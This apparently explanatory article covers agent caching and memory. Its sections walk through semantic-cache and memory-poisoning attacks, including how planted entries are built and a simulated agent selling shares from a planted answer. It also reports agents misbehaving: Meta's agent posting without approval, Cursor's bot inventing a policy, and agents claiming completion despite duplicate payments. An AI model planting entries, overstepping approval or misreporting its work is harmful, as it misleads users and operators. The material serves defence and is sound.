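In March 2026 a forum answer written by an AI agent led to a security failure at Meta. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the case, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted a reply without the engineer's approval.

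An employee followed the advice, which was inaccurate. For almost two hours, staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the failure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks. That is fair, but the incident also shows that labeling an answer as a bot's offers little protection. A note under the reply identified the author as a bot, and the employee's own comment showed that they knew this. An agent in the same position would probably have acted faster, and might not have hesitated at all.

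A company's own forum therefore needs the same caution as a public one. Stack Overflow sells a product, Stack Internal, that gives each piece of company knowledge a trust score. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026), lists the score's inputs as source, age, expertise, cross-checking and human confirmation. Agents can use the score to decide when to verify something or ask a person, and the product finds and messages a suitable expert. Stephanie Walter, an analyst quoted in the same report, warns that workplace chats and AI conversations may contain guesses, mistakes and sensitive information. A company that imports them all therefore gives its experts more to check.

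### What an unverified answer may do

An unverified answer can save a lot of work even when it is probably wrong. Suppose an agent would spend $2 on model calls to solve a problem from scratch, and can check a forum's suggestion for 10 cents. If q is the chance that the suggestion is right, the average cost of trying it first is

$0.10 + (1 − q) × $2

This is less than $2 whenever q is above 5%, so a source that is wrong nine times out of ten is still worth consulting if the check is reliable.

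Acting on the suggestion without a check requires a far better record. By the rule of three, even after 800 independent confirmations without a failure, the error rate could still be about 0.4%, more than ten times the expected-loss rule's limit for a $60 refund. When the risk is a misdirected support ticket, the limit is 4%, and 75 independent confirmations without a failure would be enough. But if agents' reports have a correlation of 0.25, no number of them is worth more than four independent ones, so confirmations alone can't justify even routing a ticket without a check.

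Hence the rule for community-written answers: they may suggest where to look, but they may not by themselves justify an action.

| Forum answer | What must support the action |
|---|---|
| "Upgrading this library stops the crash" | A test in an isolated copy |
| "The courier's system has a new code for split parcels" | The courier's documentation, then a test request |
| "Subscribers can pause for three months" | The company's current policy and the customer's account |
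| "You can deduct that cost" | The tax authority's rules, applied by someone qualified |
| "A double dose is fine" | A clinician's decision for that patient |

The second source must be independent of the first. If a blog repeats the forum post, or another agent summarises it, the operator still has only one piece of evidence. When no independent source or test exists, the agent should ask a person or not take the action.

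Telling the acting agent to follow this rule probably won't be enough, because warning labels did little to protect the models in Liu and Ding's tests. A safer design gives forum access to a separate agent that can't issue refunds or change live systems. This agent passes on only a link to an official page or a piece of code to test. The program that controls the refund tool then requires the identifier of a current policy or a passed test before allowing a refund.

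Some of what agents learn may belong in a product's documentation rather than on a forum. *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* suggests sending agents' discoveries to the people who maintain that documentation. If the courier's staff add the missing code to their manual, the next agent can learn its meaning from the organisation that defines it, without relying on votes.

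## Protecting the store from planted answers

An agent that never visits a public forum can still act on a stranger's text, because a shared semantic cache may give one customer the reply to another customer's request. So far, wrong entries in an operator's own store have been accidents like this, but someone can also create them on purpose.

### How one user's request reaches another

The attacker needs only an ordinary account:

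1. The attacker words a request so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and so that the request's embedding lies close to that of a question other people ask.
2. The cache has no match, so the model answers and the cache stores the pair.
3. A customer asks the ordinary question. The attacker's entry is the nearest match, and the cache returns its answer.

A user who receives a planted answer never sees the attacker's request that put it in the cache. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that planting an answer in a cache is worse than planting a document in a RAG system, where a model still reads the document before it answers. A cache hit sends the planted answer straight to the user.

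The expected-loss rule still holds when someone plants an answer in the store, but an error rate measured before the attack is the wrong one to use in it. Suppose 300 customers a day ask a company about refunds, and a planted answer makes its agent approve every refund. If the entry lasts a day and each mistake costs $60, the company loses $18,000. This can happen even if the company audited 9,000 hits the week before and found no errors, because that audit measured errors that arise by chance, whereas every hit on the planted entry is wrong.

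### Tests on GPTCache and three clouds

Wu and colleagues ran their attack 500 times on each system. In each run, they put 1,000 questions from public datasets in the cache and picked a target question at random. They used a language model to judge whether the reply conveyed the planted meaning. With default settings, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache, 82% on AWS, 87% on Alibaba and 89% on Azure. They didn't know which embedding model the three cloud caches used.

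A planted answer can reach people who word the target question differently. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 paraphrases of each of 20 target questions, and when the attacker had no inside knowledge of GPTCache, 95.7% of the paraphrases received the planted answer.

Raising the similarity threshold did little to stop attacks until it passed 0.95, when their success rate fell sharply. A threshold that high also prevents much legitimate reuse. Genuine entries gave some protection too, because the cache returns the nearest match and a genuine question can be nearer than the attacker's. That protection ends when the genuine entry expires or the cache deletes it to make room.

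*From Similarity to Vulnerability* reports a different attack, in which the planted request can be unrelated in meaning to the customer's question. The attack replaced the reply to about 86% of test questions on GPTCache, with similar results on AWS and Azure. Entries prepared with one public embedding model also matched 50–87% of the time in caches that used a different model, so keeping the model's identity secret is weak protection.

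When the cache held tool calls and their results, the attack's hit rate was 90.6%. The agent chose the right tool for 8.7% of tasks, down from 93.2%, and 3.2% of its answers were right, down from 87.0%.

The same researchers simulated a financial agent that could place orders through a trading tool. In a run without an attack, a user asked for investment advice based on recent news, and the agent replied cautiously and made no trade. In a second run, an attacker planted an entry whose stored response included an order to sell 5,000 shares. The user's harmless question about market news matched that entry, and the agent placed the order from the user's account. This one constructed case shows that such a trade is possible, but not how often it would happen.

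### Why a key that tolerates paraphrase can collide

An exact cache usually uses a hash function to turn each request into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing one character of the request changes the fingerprint completely, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. An attacker who wants a different request to have the same fingerprint therefore gains nothing by making the two requests similar.

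A semantic cache must give similar questions nearly the same key. If "How do I pause my plan?" and "Can I put my subscription on hold?" got very different keys, the cache would save nothing. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that this makes collisions unavoidable. Every text within a certain region around a stored question counts as a match, and an attacker can adjust a text step by step to move it towards that region. A wider region produces more legitimate hits but is also easier for an attacker to reach.

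The argument is convincing for a cache that decides by similarity alone, but it doesn't rule out protecting the cache with a second check that uses other information. For example, an attacker would have to get past PayPal's exact-match rules as well as its similarity search.

The researchers also prove a lower bound on false hits. If h is the hit rate, then

Pr(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − Pr(correctly answerable) / h

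Here "correctly answerable" means that the store holds a right answer for the request. Suppose that 20% of requests are correctly answerable and the cache serves 30%. Out of 1,000 requests, it serves 300, and at most 200 of those can be right. At least 100 are therefore wrong, which is a third of the hits:

1 − 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33

The proof applies the same count to the general case. Correct hits can't outnumber the requests that have a correct answer in the store, so any hits beyond that number must be wrong.

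The bound can help detect thresholds that are too loose. If a sample of traffic shows that only 20% of requests repeat something in the store, a 30% hit rate means some hits are wrong. But when the hit rate is 20% or lower, the bound is zero or negative and gives no information, even though many hits may still be wrong. It also can't reveal an attack, since one planted entry barely changes the hit rate of a busy cache.

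### What an F1 score of 0.87 leaves exposed

Wu and colleagues first tried three existing kinds of filter on the attacker's requests. One flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Another rewords each request before using it, and the third uses classifiers trained to recognise hostile instructions. Their average F1 scores were 0.37, 0.53 and 0.50, respectively.

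An F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are planted, and recall is the share of planted items that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The perplexity filter had nearly perfect recall but a precision of about 0.22, so almost four in five of its alarms were false. The classifiers raised no false alarms, but in one setting they missed every planted request because those requests looked harmless on their own.

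Wu and colleagues built a detector that flags stored answers that are improbable replies to the customer's question. It reached an F1 score of 0.87. Against attackers without inside knowledge, its recall was between 0.81 and 0.85, so it missed 15–19% of planted answers. The detector works best on factual questions. A planted recommendation for an obscure product is a natural reply to "What is the best VR device today?", and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss it.

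F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is a poor fit for an agent. A false alarm costs about two cents for a fresh model call, while a missed entry may cost $60 each time a customer receives it. Recall therefore matters far more, but only up to a point, because a filter that rejects everything has perfect recall and is equivalent to turning the cache off.

An attacker can also try again. If 16% of planted answers get past a detector and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of four gets through is

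1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

A recall of 84% measured on single attempts overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying, even though real attempts aren't independent and an operator may notice repeated failures.

### Detectors tested by other researchers

Detectors tend to do worse in later tests by other groups. *LaCache* reports that 41–72% of planted answers got past a check like Wu and colleagues' when the entries were designed to seem natural to a language model. LaCache's own method, which compares the opening of a fresh answer with that of the stored one, let through 0–14% and kept 93% of legitimate hits. When the false content came after the opening words, 17% of attempts succeeded.

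Zhang and colleagues then tested LaCache on planted wrong answers worded much like the right ones, and it blocked fewer than 40%. Their own detector looks for extra text in the stored question, which planted entries commonly use to produce the false answer. It deletes parts of the stored question and measures its similarity to the customer's question again. Shortening an honest paraphrase usually makes it less similar, while removing the extra text from a planted entry makes it more similar. A second check looks for traces of the deleted text in the stored answer, so a harmless addition such as "please answer briefly" doesn't usually cause a rejection.

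The table shows the share of planted entries each method blocked when the researchers set it to reject about 5% of legitimate hits. The researchers devised the wrong-fact attack themselves and took the other two attacks from the studies described above.

| Method | Fluent wrong facts | Wu and colleagues' attack | Collision attack | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24% | 37% | 96% | None |
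| Perplexity of the two questions | 5% | 2% | 43% | 79 ms |
| LaCache | 39% | 37% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Deletion test | 82% | 96% | 98% | 0.02 ms |

The deletion test is fast because the cache prepares the shortened questions when it stores an entry. The block rates understate how well it worked, since many of the entries that got past it no longer produced the false answer. For the wrong-fact attack, the share of attempts that gave a customer a poisoned answer fell from 30.0% to 0.6%. Attackers who knew how the detector worked succeeded at most 8.7% of the time.

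These results depend on two assumptions. The model must answer every honest wording of the question correctly, so the method offers no protection against an attacker who finds a question the model gets wrong. The cache must also keep the whole request. GPTCache can strip part of a request before matching, which could remove the text the detector needs to find.

All three detectors performed best in the papers that introduced them, so the deletion test will probably also do worse against the next attack.

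### Planted memories

Even if each customer has a separate cache, an agent with long-term memory may save a claim from a web page, email or shared document it reads for a customer and use that claim in a later task. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes the security analyst David Kasabji, who says that an ordinary hostile instruction usually stops affecting the agent when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may influence it weeks later.

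TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains text hidden from human visitors. The text names a certain firm as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, the assistant recommends the firm.

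OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its top ten for AI agents. The category covers false or hostile content that an agent stores and continues to trust. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists it as ASI06 in the 2026 edition.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If a developer copied a project, let the agent help, and approved the installation of a missing package, hostile text from the package could reach the agent's memory and settings and affect its work on other projects, even after a restart. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic stopped including user memories in the agent's system prompt, the instructions it gives the most weight.

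Much of the evidence for these attacks comes from laboratories. Wu and colleagues attacked only their own cloud deployments, and Cisco's researchers found the Claude Code flaw themselves. MINJA, a widely cited memory attack, planted its entries more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour about 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) warns that those figures came from idealised conditions. The tests also used small or older models. TechRadar notes that researchers have done little work on realistic deployments.

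There is better evidence that people try to plant answers. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. Many were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses promoting themselves, some in health and finance. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and found that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

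A lack of reported cache attacks is only weak reassurance, because a planted answer, like any false hit, looks normal on the operator's dashboard.

### Comparing the defences

Some defences stop strangers from writing to the store or limit who can receive the entries they write, while others try to recognise bad entries afterwards.

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through | Main cost |
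|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each user | One user planting answers for another | False claims in pages and documents that the user's own agent reads | All reuse between users |
| Separate store for each organisation | Planting by outsiders | Planting by anyone who shares the store | Reuse between organisations |
| No writing from untrusted requests | Entries created by a customer's request | Staff errors and loose matches | Staff time and fewer stored answers |
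| Exact match for anything that triggers an action | Collisions between different requests | Entries whose key omits something the model read | Reuse between paraphrases |
| Provenance check at each reading | Entries from sources that may not guide the action | Errors from trusted sources | Record-keeping and some useful entries |
| Expiry | Old entries, once the attacker has stopped | An attacker who plants the entry again | More misses |
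| Detector | Most attacks of a known kind | New kinds of attack and repeated attempts | Up to several seconds per hit and about 5% of good hits |

A separate store for each organisation suits a software company whose clients are businesses. It does little for a shop or a subscription service, where all customers share one store and any of them could plant an answer for the others. These companies need a separate store for each customer, or a shared store that customers' requests can't change.

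Wu and colleagues object that giving each user a separate store defeats the purpose of a semantic cache, since one person rarely asks the same thing twice. But an agent that issues refunds loses little by giving up a shared store. If it receives 10,000 requests a month and answers 30% of them from a shared store, saving two cents each time, it saves $60 a month, and one mistaken refund of that size would cancel the saving.

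Blocking customers from writing to the store preserves more of the benefit. The operator can find popular questions in its logs, rewrite each in its own words, and store the model's answer to the rewritten question after checking it. An attacker's influence depends on the wording of their request, which never enters the store. AWS's verified cache and Mozilla.ai's cq restrict writes in similar ways.

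Exact matching prevents attackers from exploiting matches between similar questions, but only if the key includes everything that influenced the answer. If the model also read earlier messages or a retrieved document, but the key contains only the latest message, an attacker could change the answer without changing the key.

Expiry limits how long a planted answer can do damage but won't stop a determined attacker. The attack still worked on Alibaba's cache, which deletes entries after 10 seconds by default. Wu and colleagues estimate that keeping one planted answer in place for a day would cost the attacker about 90 cents.

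For agent memory, the most useful protection is provenance that later processing can't erase. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) identifies three ways a false claim can lose its link to an untrusted source: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker makes several sources appear to confirm it. Existing defences failed in up to 68% of such tests. The proposed system sets an entry's authority by its origin when the agent first writes it, and raises that authority only after confirmation that fake identities can't supply. No attack succeeded against this system on any of the eight models tested, and legitimate uses still worked. The system protects against untrusted sources gaining authority, but not against errors from trusted sources.

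The threshold for a trust score is hard to set. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that a strict threshold can block every entry, while a loose one misses subtle attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that save and retrieve memories freely are more exposed to poisoning but do better on long tasks, so being selective about what to remember can hurt performance. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that few defences have been tested against false information from an agent's own tools.

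In June, Microsoft (2026) recommended controlling access to memory with ordinary software, because instructions to a model are not a reliable security boundary. For a refund agent, that means a program should check each entry's origin and withhold from the model any that came from a customer or a web page. Microsoft also advises logging each change to memory and how the memory later influenced the agent. A shared cache needs the same kind of log. Without one, a company that deletes a planted refund answer can't tell which of that day's 300 refunds to check.

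## Reusing plans and tool results when the agent takes the action

Besides text, agents store plans, tool calls and tool results. For a refund, the plan is the order of steps: identify the customer, find the charge, read the policy, pay. A tool call is one of those steps written as a complete command, with an account number and an amount filled in. A tool result is what the command returned, such as "charge of $60, paid on 2 March". Even an accurate record of one refund can lead an agent to make a mistake with the next, because the customer, the amount and perhaps the policy are different. The plan has the fewest details specific to the old case, and several recent systems reuse only the plan.

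### Agentic Plan Caching

In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) built a store of plans for agents that alternate between planning and acting. A large model plans, and a cheaper model with access to the documents carries out each step. In one example, a user asks for Costco's 2019 working capital ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities).

1. A small model reduces the request to a keyword for its general aim, here "working capital ratio".
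2. The program looks for exactly that keyword in the store. It finds nothing, so the large model plans from scratch: ask for the two figures, then divide.
3. After the agent finishes, a filter drops the model's reasoning from the record, and a small model removes names and numbers. The program stores the resulting template under the keyword.
4. Later, a user asks for Best Buy's ratio in 2021. The keyword matches, and a small model fills in the new company and year.
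5. The acting model reads $12,540 million and $10,521 million from Best Buy's accounts, and the agent answers 1.19.

Costco's figures never enter the new answer. A semantic cache that matched the two questions would have returned Costco's ratio, 1.01.

Across the benchmarks, costs fell by 50% on average, and the agent kept 96.6% of the accuracy it had when the large model planned every task. Delay fell by 27%, but that figure comes from 100 questions in one benchmark, FinanceBench, which covers company accounts.

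Accuracy fell unevenly. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, it slipped from 37.6% to 37.0%. On FinanceBench it fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, or 11 more wrong answers in 200 questions, while the total cost fell from $4.03 to $1.86, a saving of about a cent per question. Under the expected-loss rule, that saving justifies 5.5 points of extra error only if a mistake costs less than about 20 cents. A user who gets a wrong ratio can ask again, but if the same increase in errors applied to $60 refunds that the company couldn't recover, each cent saved would add $3.30 in expected losses.

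Benchmark accuracy also counts only final answers, so an agent that reads the wrong page gets full marks if it notices and then reads the right one. But if an agent refunds the wrong order before correcting itself, the first payment is still lost.

Part of the lost accuracy seems to come from the small model that fills in the templates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on FinanceBench rose to 90.0%, although it fell slightly on maths problems about tables. Looser matching reduced accuracy more. Accepting keywords with a similarity above 0.6 raised the hit rate from 46% to 64% but cut accuracy to 77%. Giving the small model the full record of an old task instead of a template cut accuracy to 72%.

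Matching on exact keywords is also risky because the prompt instructs the model to leave out details. A refund for a duplicate charge and a refund for a damaged parcel might both become "refund request", even though they need different checks. The paper describes storing a template only after a correct run, but its printed algorithm stores one whenever a run ends, so an operator would have to add the check for correctness.

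### Plan reuse in assistants and robots

*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) applies the idea to phone assistants. Its system, AgentReuse, sorts requests by intent, such as "book" or "play", removes the details and compares what is left. A request for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing and one for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai both become roughly "Book a ticket from to", so they can share a plan. Under that plan, the assistant looks up the date, flights and trains, compares prices, checks the user's diary and recommends a trip. When it reuses the plan, it repeats every lookup because flights and prices change.

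In tests of 20 requests, each run five times, the reused plan gave the same result as a new one in 93 of 100 runs. The paper also reports 93% less planning delay, but that figure assumes a dataset in which 93% of requests successfully reused a plan. Elsewhere, the paper puts the share of identical or similar requests at about 30%, and at that rate the saving couldn't exceed about 30%.

*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) describes a system in which simulated robots act on a stored plan while a language model checks it in the background. The store records which plan usually follows which. For example, after a plan to pick up an object, the next plan was to put it in a container 60% of the time. Each entry also lists the conditions under which one plan followed the other, such as how many objects the robot was holding, and the program skips entries whose conditions don't match the current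 situation. When the model's result arrives, the program either keeps the current plan or replaces it.

Across four benchmarks and three models, the success rate rose by 22 percentage points on average, delay fell by 65% and token use fell by half. Most of the gain came from weaker models on tasks they had been failing. With GPT-5, the strongest model tested, the average gain was under 2 points. On a task that involved moving objects, robots succeeded 24% of the time with a fixed store and 71% when the background model could update the store and replace plans.

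Stored plans failed when, for example, another robot had already taken the object. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a correction may arrive several steps late. A robot that picks up the wrong cup can usually put it down, but an agent that sends money to the wrong account may not get it back, so a payment must be checked before it is sent.

### Tools that read and tools that write

A tool that only reads, such as an order lookup, doesn't change any records, so an agent may reuse its result until the result expires. Zhai and colleagues suggest an expiry of 60 seconds for live data, five minutes for calculations and an hour for fixed knowledge. They also don't store anything that expires within a minute, so their defaults exclude live data. A language model labels each call, and fixed rules then determine whether to store the result. In 50 test calls, the model confused a read with a command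 once. That is accurate enough for weather lookups, but an engineer should manually label any tool that moves money.

An expiry time doesn't account for changes the agent makes itself. If an agent reads that a subscription is active, pauses it, and immediately reads the status again to confirm, a store with a five-minute expiry would still return "active", and the agent might tell the customer that the pause had failed. *TVCACHE* avoids this by reusing a result only if the earlier calls that could have changed something were the same and in the same order. It served up to 70% of tool calls from the store and cut the median tool time by a factor of up to 6.9. However, it was built for training models, where each run has a private copy of the system. Customers and staff also change a live billing system, so the agent can't rely on its own history and has to read the record again.

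The stored result of a write is different, because returning last week's "refund sent" does not issue a new refund. A company can keep that result in the record of the old case, but the agent must never return it for a new request. The agent can reuse it only when retrying the very same operation, and the payment service must be able to recognise the retry.

### A refund, step by step

A customer writes that a subscription company charged them $60 for a renewal after they had cancelled, and asks for a refund. The cache holds a plan template from earlier cases that gives the order of the steps, names the tools, and leaves everything else blank.

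| Step | Where the information comes from | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | The current login | A refund to the customer in the old case |
| 2. Choose the plan | The store, plus a check of the type of refund | A plan meant for damaged parcels |
| 3. Read the order's status, date and earlier refunds | The order database | An unpaid or already refunded order |
| 4. Read the refund policy | The current version | A deadline that has changed since the old case |
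| 5. Calculate the amount | A program, using the order | An amount left over from the old case |
| 6. Create and save a request key | The refund program | A second payment after a retry |
| 7. Check the conditions again and pay | The order database and payment service | A refund that a colleague issued after step 3 |
| 8. Read the refund back | The payment service | A missing or incomplete payment |
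| 9. Write the log | All the steps above | None at the time, but staff can later find every refund that used a faulty plan |

Step 7 is necessary because even a live read is a few seconds old when the money moves. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) lists four common failures, including one in which an action was valid when the agent checked the record, but someone changed the record before the action ran. Reading the order again before paying would shorten the gap between the read and the payment, but a conditional write closes it. The program sends the order's version number from step 3, and the database accepts the change only if that number is still current. If a separate company handles payments, the program can first use a conditional write to mark the order "refund pending", which stops anyone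 else from refunding it, and then pay.

In step 8, the program has to compare the order number and the amount, because a record can exist but be incomplete. It can safely repeat this check because reading the record doesn't change anything.

The log should record the template and its version, the policy version, the time of each live read, the request key and the outcome. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes a similar record for an agent that writes investment briefings, including whether each source was live, a local copy or a fallback. The paper also compares rules in code with instructions in a prompt. The code's checks passed in all 270 runs across three models, while some violations reached the reader when the rules were only in the prompt. A program should therefore enforce steps 5 to 8, and the model should interpret the customer's message.

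The records can't reveal every misunderstanding. For example, the customer may only have wanted to know whether a refund was possible. Before step 6, the agent can state the amount and ask the customer to confirm it, which takes no staff time.

### Preventing a second payment

Suppose the payment service doesn't reply in step 7. The refund may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply got lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services with faults of this kind, in 25,930 runs. When an action had taken effect but its acknowledgement was lost, the six leading models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had worked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent another, and 56% of runs ended with a duplicate. When the network delivered one request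 twice, 74% of runs did. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Until the original request arrives, the records look the same as if it had been lost, so checking them more carefully doesn't help. Waiting works if the company knows the longest possible delay. With delays of up to two hours, a one-hour wait led to the right number of actions in 84% of runs.

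A request key works better. The program sends a unique identifier with the refund, and the payment service carries out at most one request with that identifier. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the original result. When a program attached the keys, 94% of runs with the same long delays had the right number of actions. Across a wider set of faults, just offering keys on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, and having a program attach them raised the share of fully correct runs to 99%.

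The key has to stay the same on every attempt. In Li's tests of delayed requests, retries with the original key never caused a duplicate, but both retries with a new key did. In a small pilot in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a model that supplied its own keys issued new ones for the same operation, and the keys didn't reduce harm. The program should therefore create the key and save it before the first attempt.

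What goes into the key also matters. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes computing the key from chosen input fields and returning the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. If those fields were only the customer and the amount, a customer who returned two $30 items on the same day would get only one refund. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues include the agent's identity and a block of time, so a retry by a different agent, or just after the block ended, would have a new key and could repeat the payment. For the renewal, a key that identifies the charge and the refund decision would avoid both problems.

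A key doesn't show whether the refund was right. Trofimov and Novikov studied agents, mostly in a simulated shopping app, whose code had failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that 24.6% of the agents' recoveries left harm behind. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample repeated an action, and the rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Keys computed from the content of each call would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in none of the six that involved a wrong new action. In 30 runs, they would also have matched actions that the task required. The refund program therefore needs to check the conditions for payment as well as the key.

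### Standing in for a human reviewer

A program checks only the conditions someone thought to include, so it can miss something odd that a person might notice. Several other controls can partly make up for this.

Spending limits cap the loss from whatever gets past the checks, including a hijacked tool call. With a daily limit of $1,000 on unreviewed refunds, the planted answer that led to 300 refunds of $60 in a day would have led to only 16. The payment program has to enforce the limit. It also has to count totals by day and by customer, because an agent limited only to $60 per refund can still send many refunds.

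Delaying an action gives the company time to catch a mistake. The agent can tell the customer that the refund is on its way, and the payment program can hold it for an hour while another program compares the day's refunds with a normal day's. The delay prevents a loss only if a person or program checks the refunds during that hour.

An agent can also start with a reversible step, which leaves time to catch mistakes. For example, it can end a customer's access today but keep the saved data for 30 days. When a task involves several changes, the system can hold them all until every step has succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov mention this approach but didn't test it.

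When a check fails or gives an unclear result, the agent should refuse the action or hand the case to a person, along with the log. In Li's tests, leading models that couldn't see whether an action had worked asked a simulated operator, unprompted, in 87% of runs with relevant faults, and 13% of runs ended with a duplicate. When the models could check for themselves, the duplicate rate was 28–31% for actions without keys.

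A safety layer can also make an agent less cautious. In one test with delayed requests, GPT-6 Sol received a message from a program saying that the program would check before allowing any identical retry. The model then consulted the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because neither the program nor the model could detect requests still in transit. The refund program should therefore force the handover to a person rather than leave it to the model, and should hold the refund if no one is available.

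### Whether the live checks cancel the saving

A stored plan can save money even if the agent has to read everything afresh, because an agent with a new plan has to make the same reads and planning is the expensive part. When Zhang and colleagues ran FinanceBench without any reuse, the large planning model accounted for 97% of the cost, or about 2 cents per question, while the model that read the documents accounted for just over 1%. Filling in a stored template cost about 0.02 cents.

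The refund needs perhaps seven reads. Reads from a company's own database cost almost nothing, but the estimate below uses 0.16 cents for each, the price Zhai and colleagues list for a weather query.

| | New plan | Stored plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2.0¢ | 0.02¢ |
| Five reads before the payment | 0.8¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Two checks, at the payment and after it | 0.3¢ | 0.3¢ |
| Total | 3.1¢ | 1.1¢ |

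The stored plan saves 2 cents, or almost two-thirds of the cost. Even if reuse meant paying for all seven reads, it would still save 0.9 cents. The reads take about 1.4 seconds, at 0.2 seconds each, while planning took about 18 seconds per question in the FinanceBench test without reuse.

The estimate assumes that an ordinary program makes the reads. A stored plan saves a much smaller share if a model reconsiders the case after every tool call. Agents in Li's tests used about 15,500 tokens per task, while a ticket-booking plan that Li and colleagues measured took about 2,000.

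Two cents is also very little compared with a $60 mistake, so the expected-loss rule still allows only 0.033 percentage points of extra error after all the checks. If stored plans added 5.5 points of error, as they did on FinanceBench, the checks would have to catch 99.4% of those mistakes. Live reads can probably catch nearly all wrong names and amounts, but a plan for the wrong kind of refund is harder to detect. For a request as common as a refund, a company can have an engineer write the steps once and staff review them, instead of having the agent rely on a template from an old run. Templates that an agent extracts for itself are better suited to rarer tasks where mistakes are cheap to fix.

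## Customer support and finance

Most of the costs in the examples so far come from wrong actions, such as $60 for a mistaken refund. A company can also lose money because of what its system writes, before any agent acts on it. Courts and journalists have documented several such cases in customer support. In finance, companies also have legal duties that savings on model calls can't offset.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

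The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two flights, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months arguing with the airline.

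Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

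The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its case by relying on contract terms it never produced. The airline also gave no details of how its chatbot worked, so the reply may or may not have been cached. The tribunal's reasoning would apply either way, and a link to the correct policy would not excuse a wrong cached answer.

The award was worth about US$600. If every wrong answer about fares cost that much, saving two cents per reuse would justify only one extra error in 30,000 reuses. Most customers who receive a wrong answer never make a claim. If one in 50 did, the average loss would be $12 and the limit would be one extra error in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The limit for a reply that costs fifty cents when wrong is 4 percentage points, so an answer that states a company's terms shouldn't be treated as ordinary help text.

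The case also shows a gap in the refund procedure described earlier. An agent that read only the current policy would have refused Moffatt's claim, as Air Canada's staff did, and the tribunal made the airline pay anyway. A refund agent needs a record of what the company has told the customer, including any stored answers. If that record conflicts with the policy, the agent should pass the claim to a person.

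### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that switching devices logged them out. A support bot called Sam told them by email that this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that no such policy existed. A co-founder apologised and said the company was investigating a bug, but users had already reported cancelling their subscriptions.

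A semantic cache could make this kind of mistake worse, though Goldman's account doesn't mention one. When a product breaks, many customers ask the same new question within hours. If the model generates a made-up explanation for the first customer, the cache can repeat it to the rest. A verifier trained on earlier traffic may not help, as the drift at Comcast showed. One defence is to require any reply that mentions a policy to include the identifier of a current policy document. Sam's reply would have failed that check because there was no document to cite.

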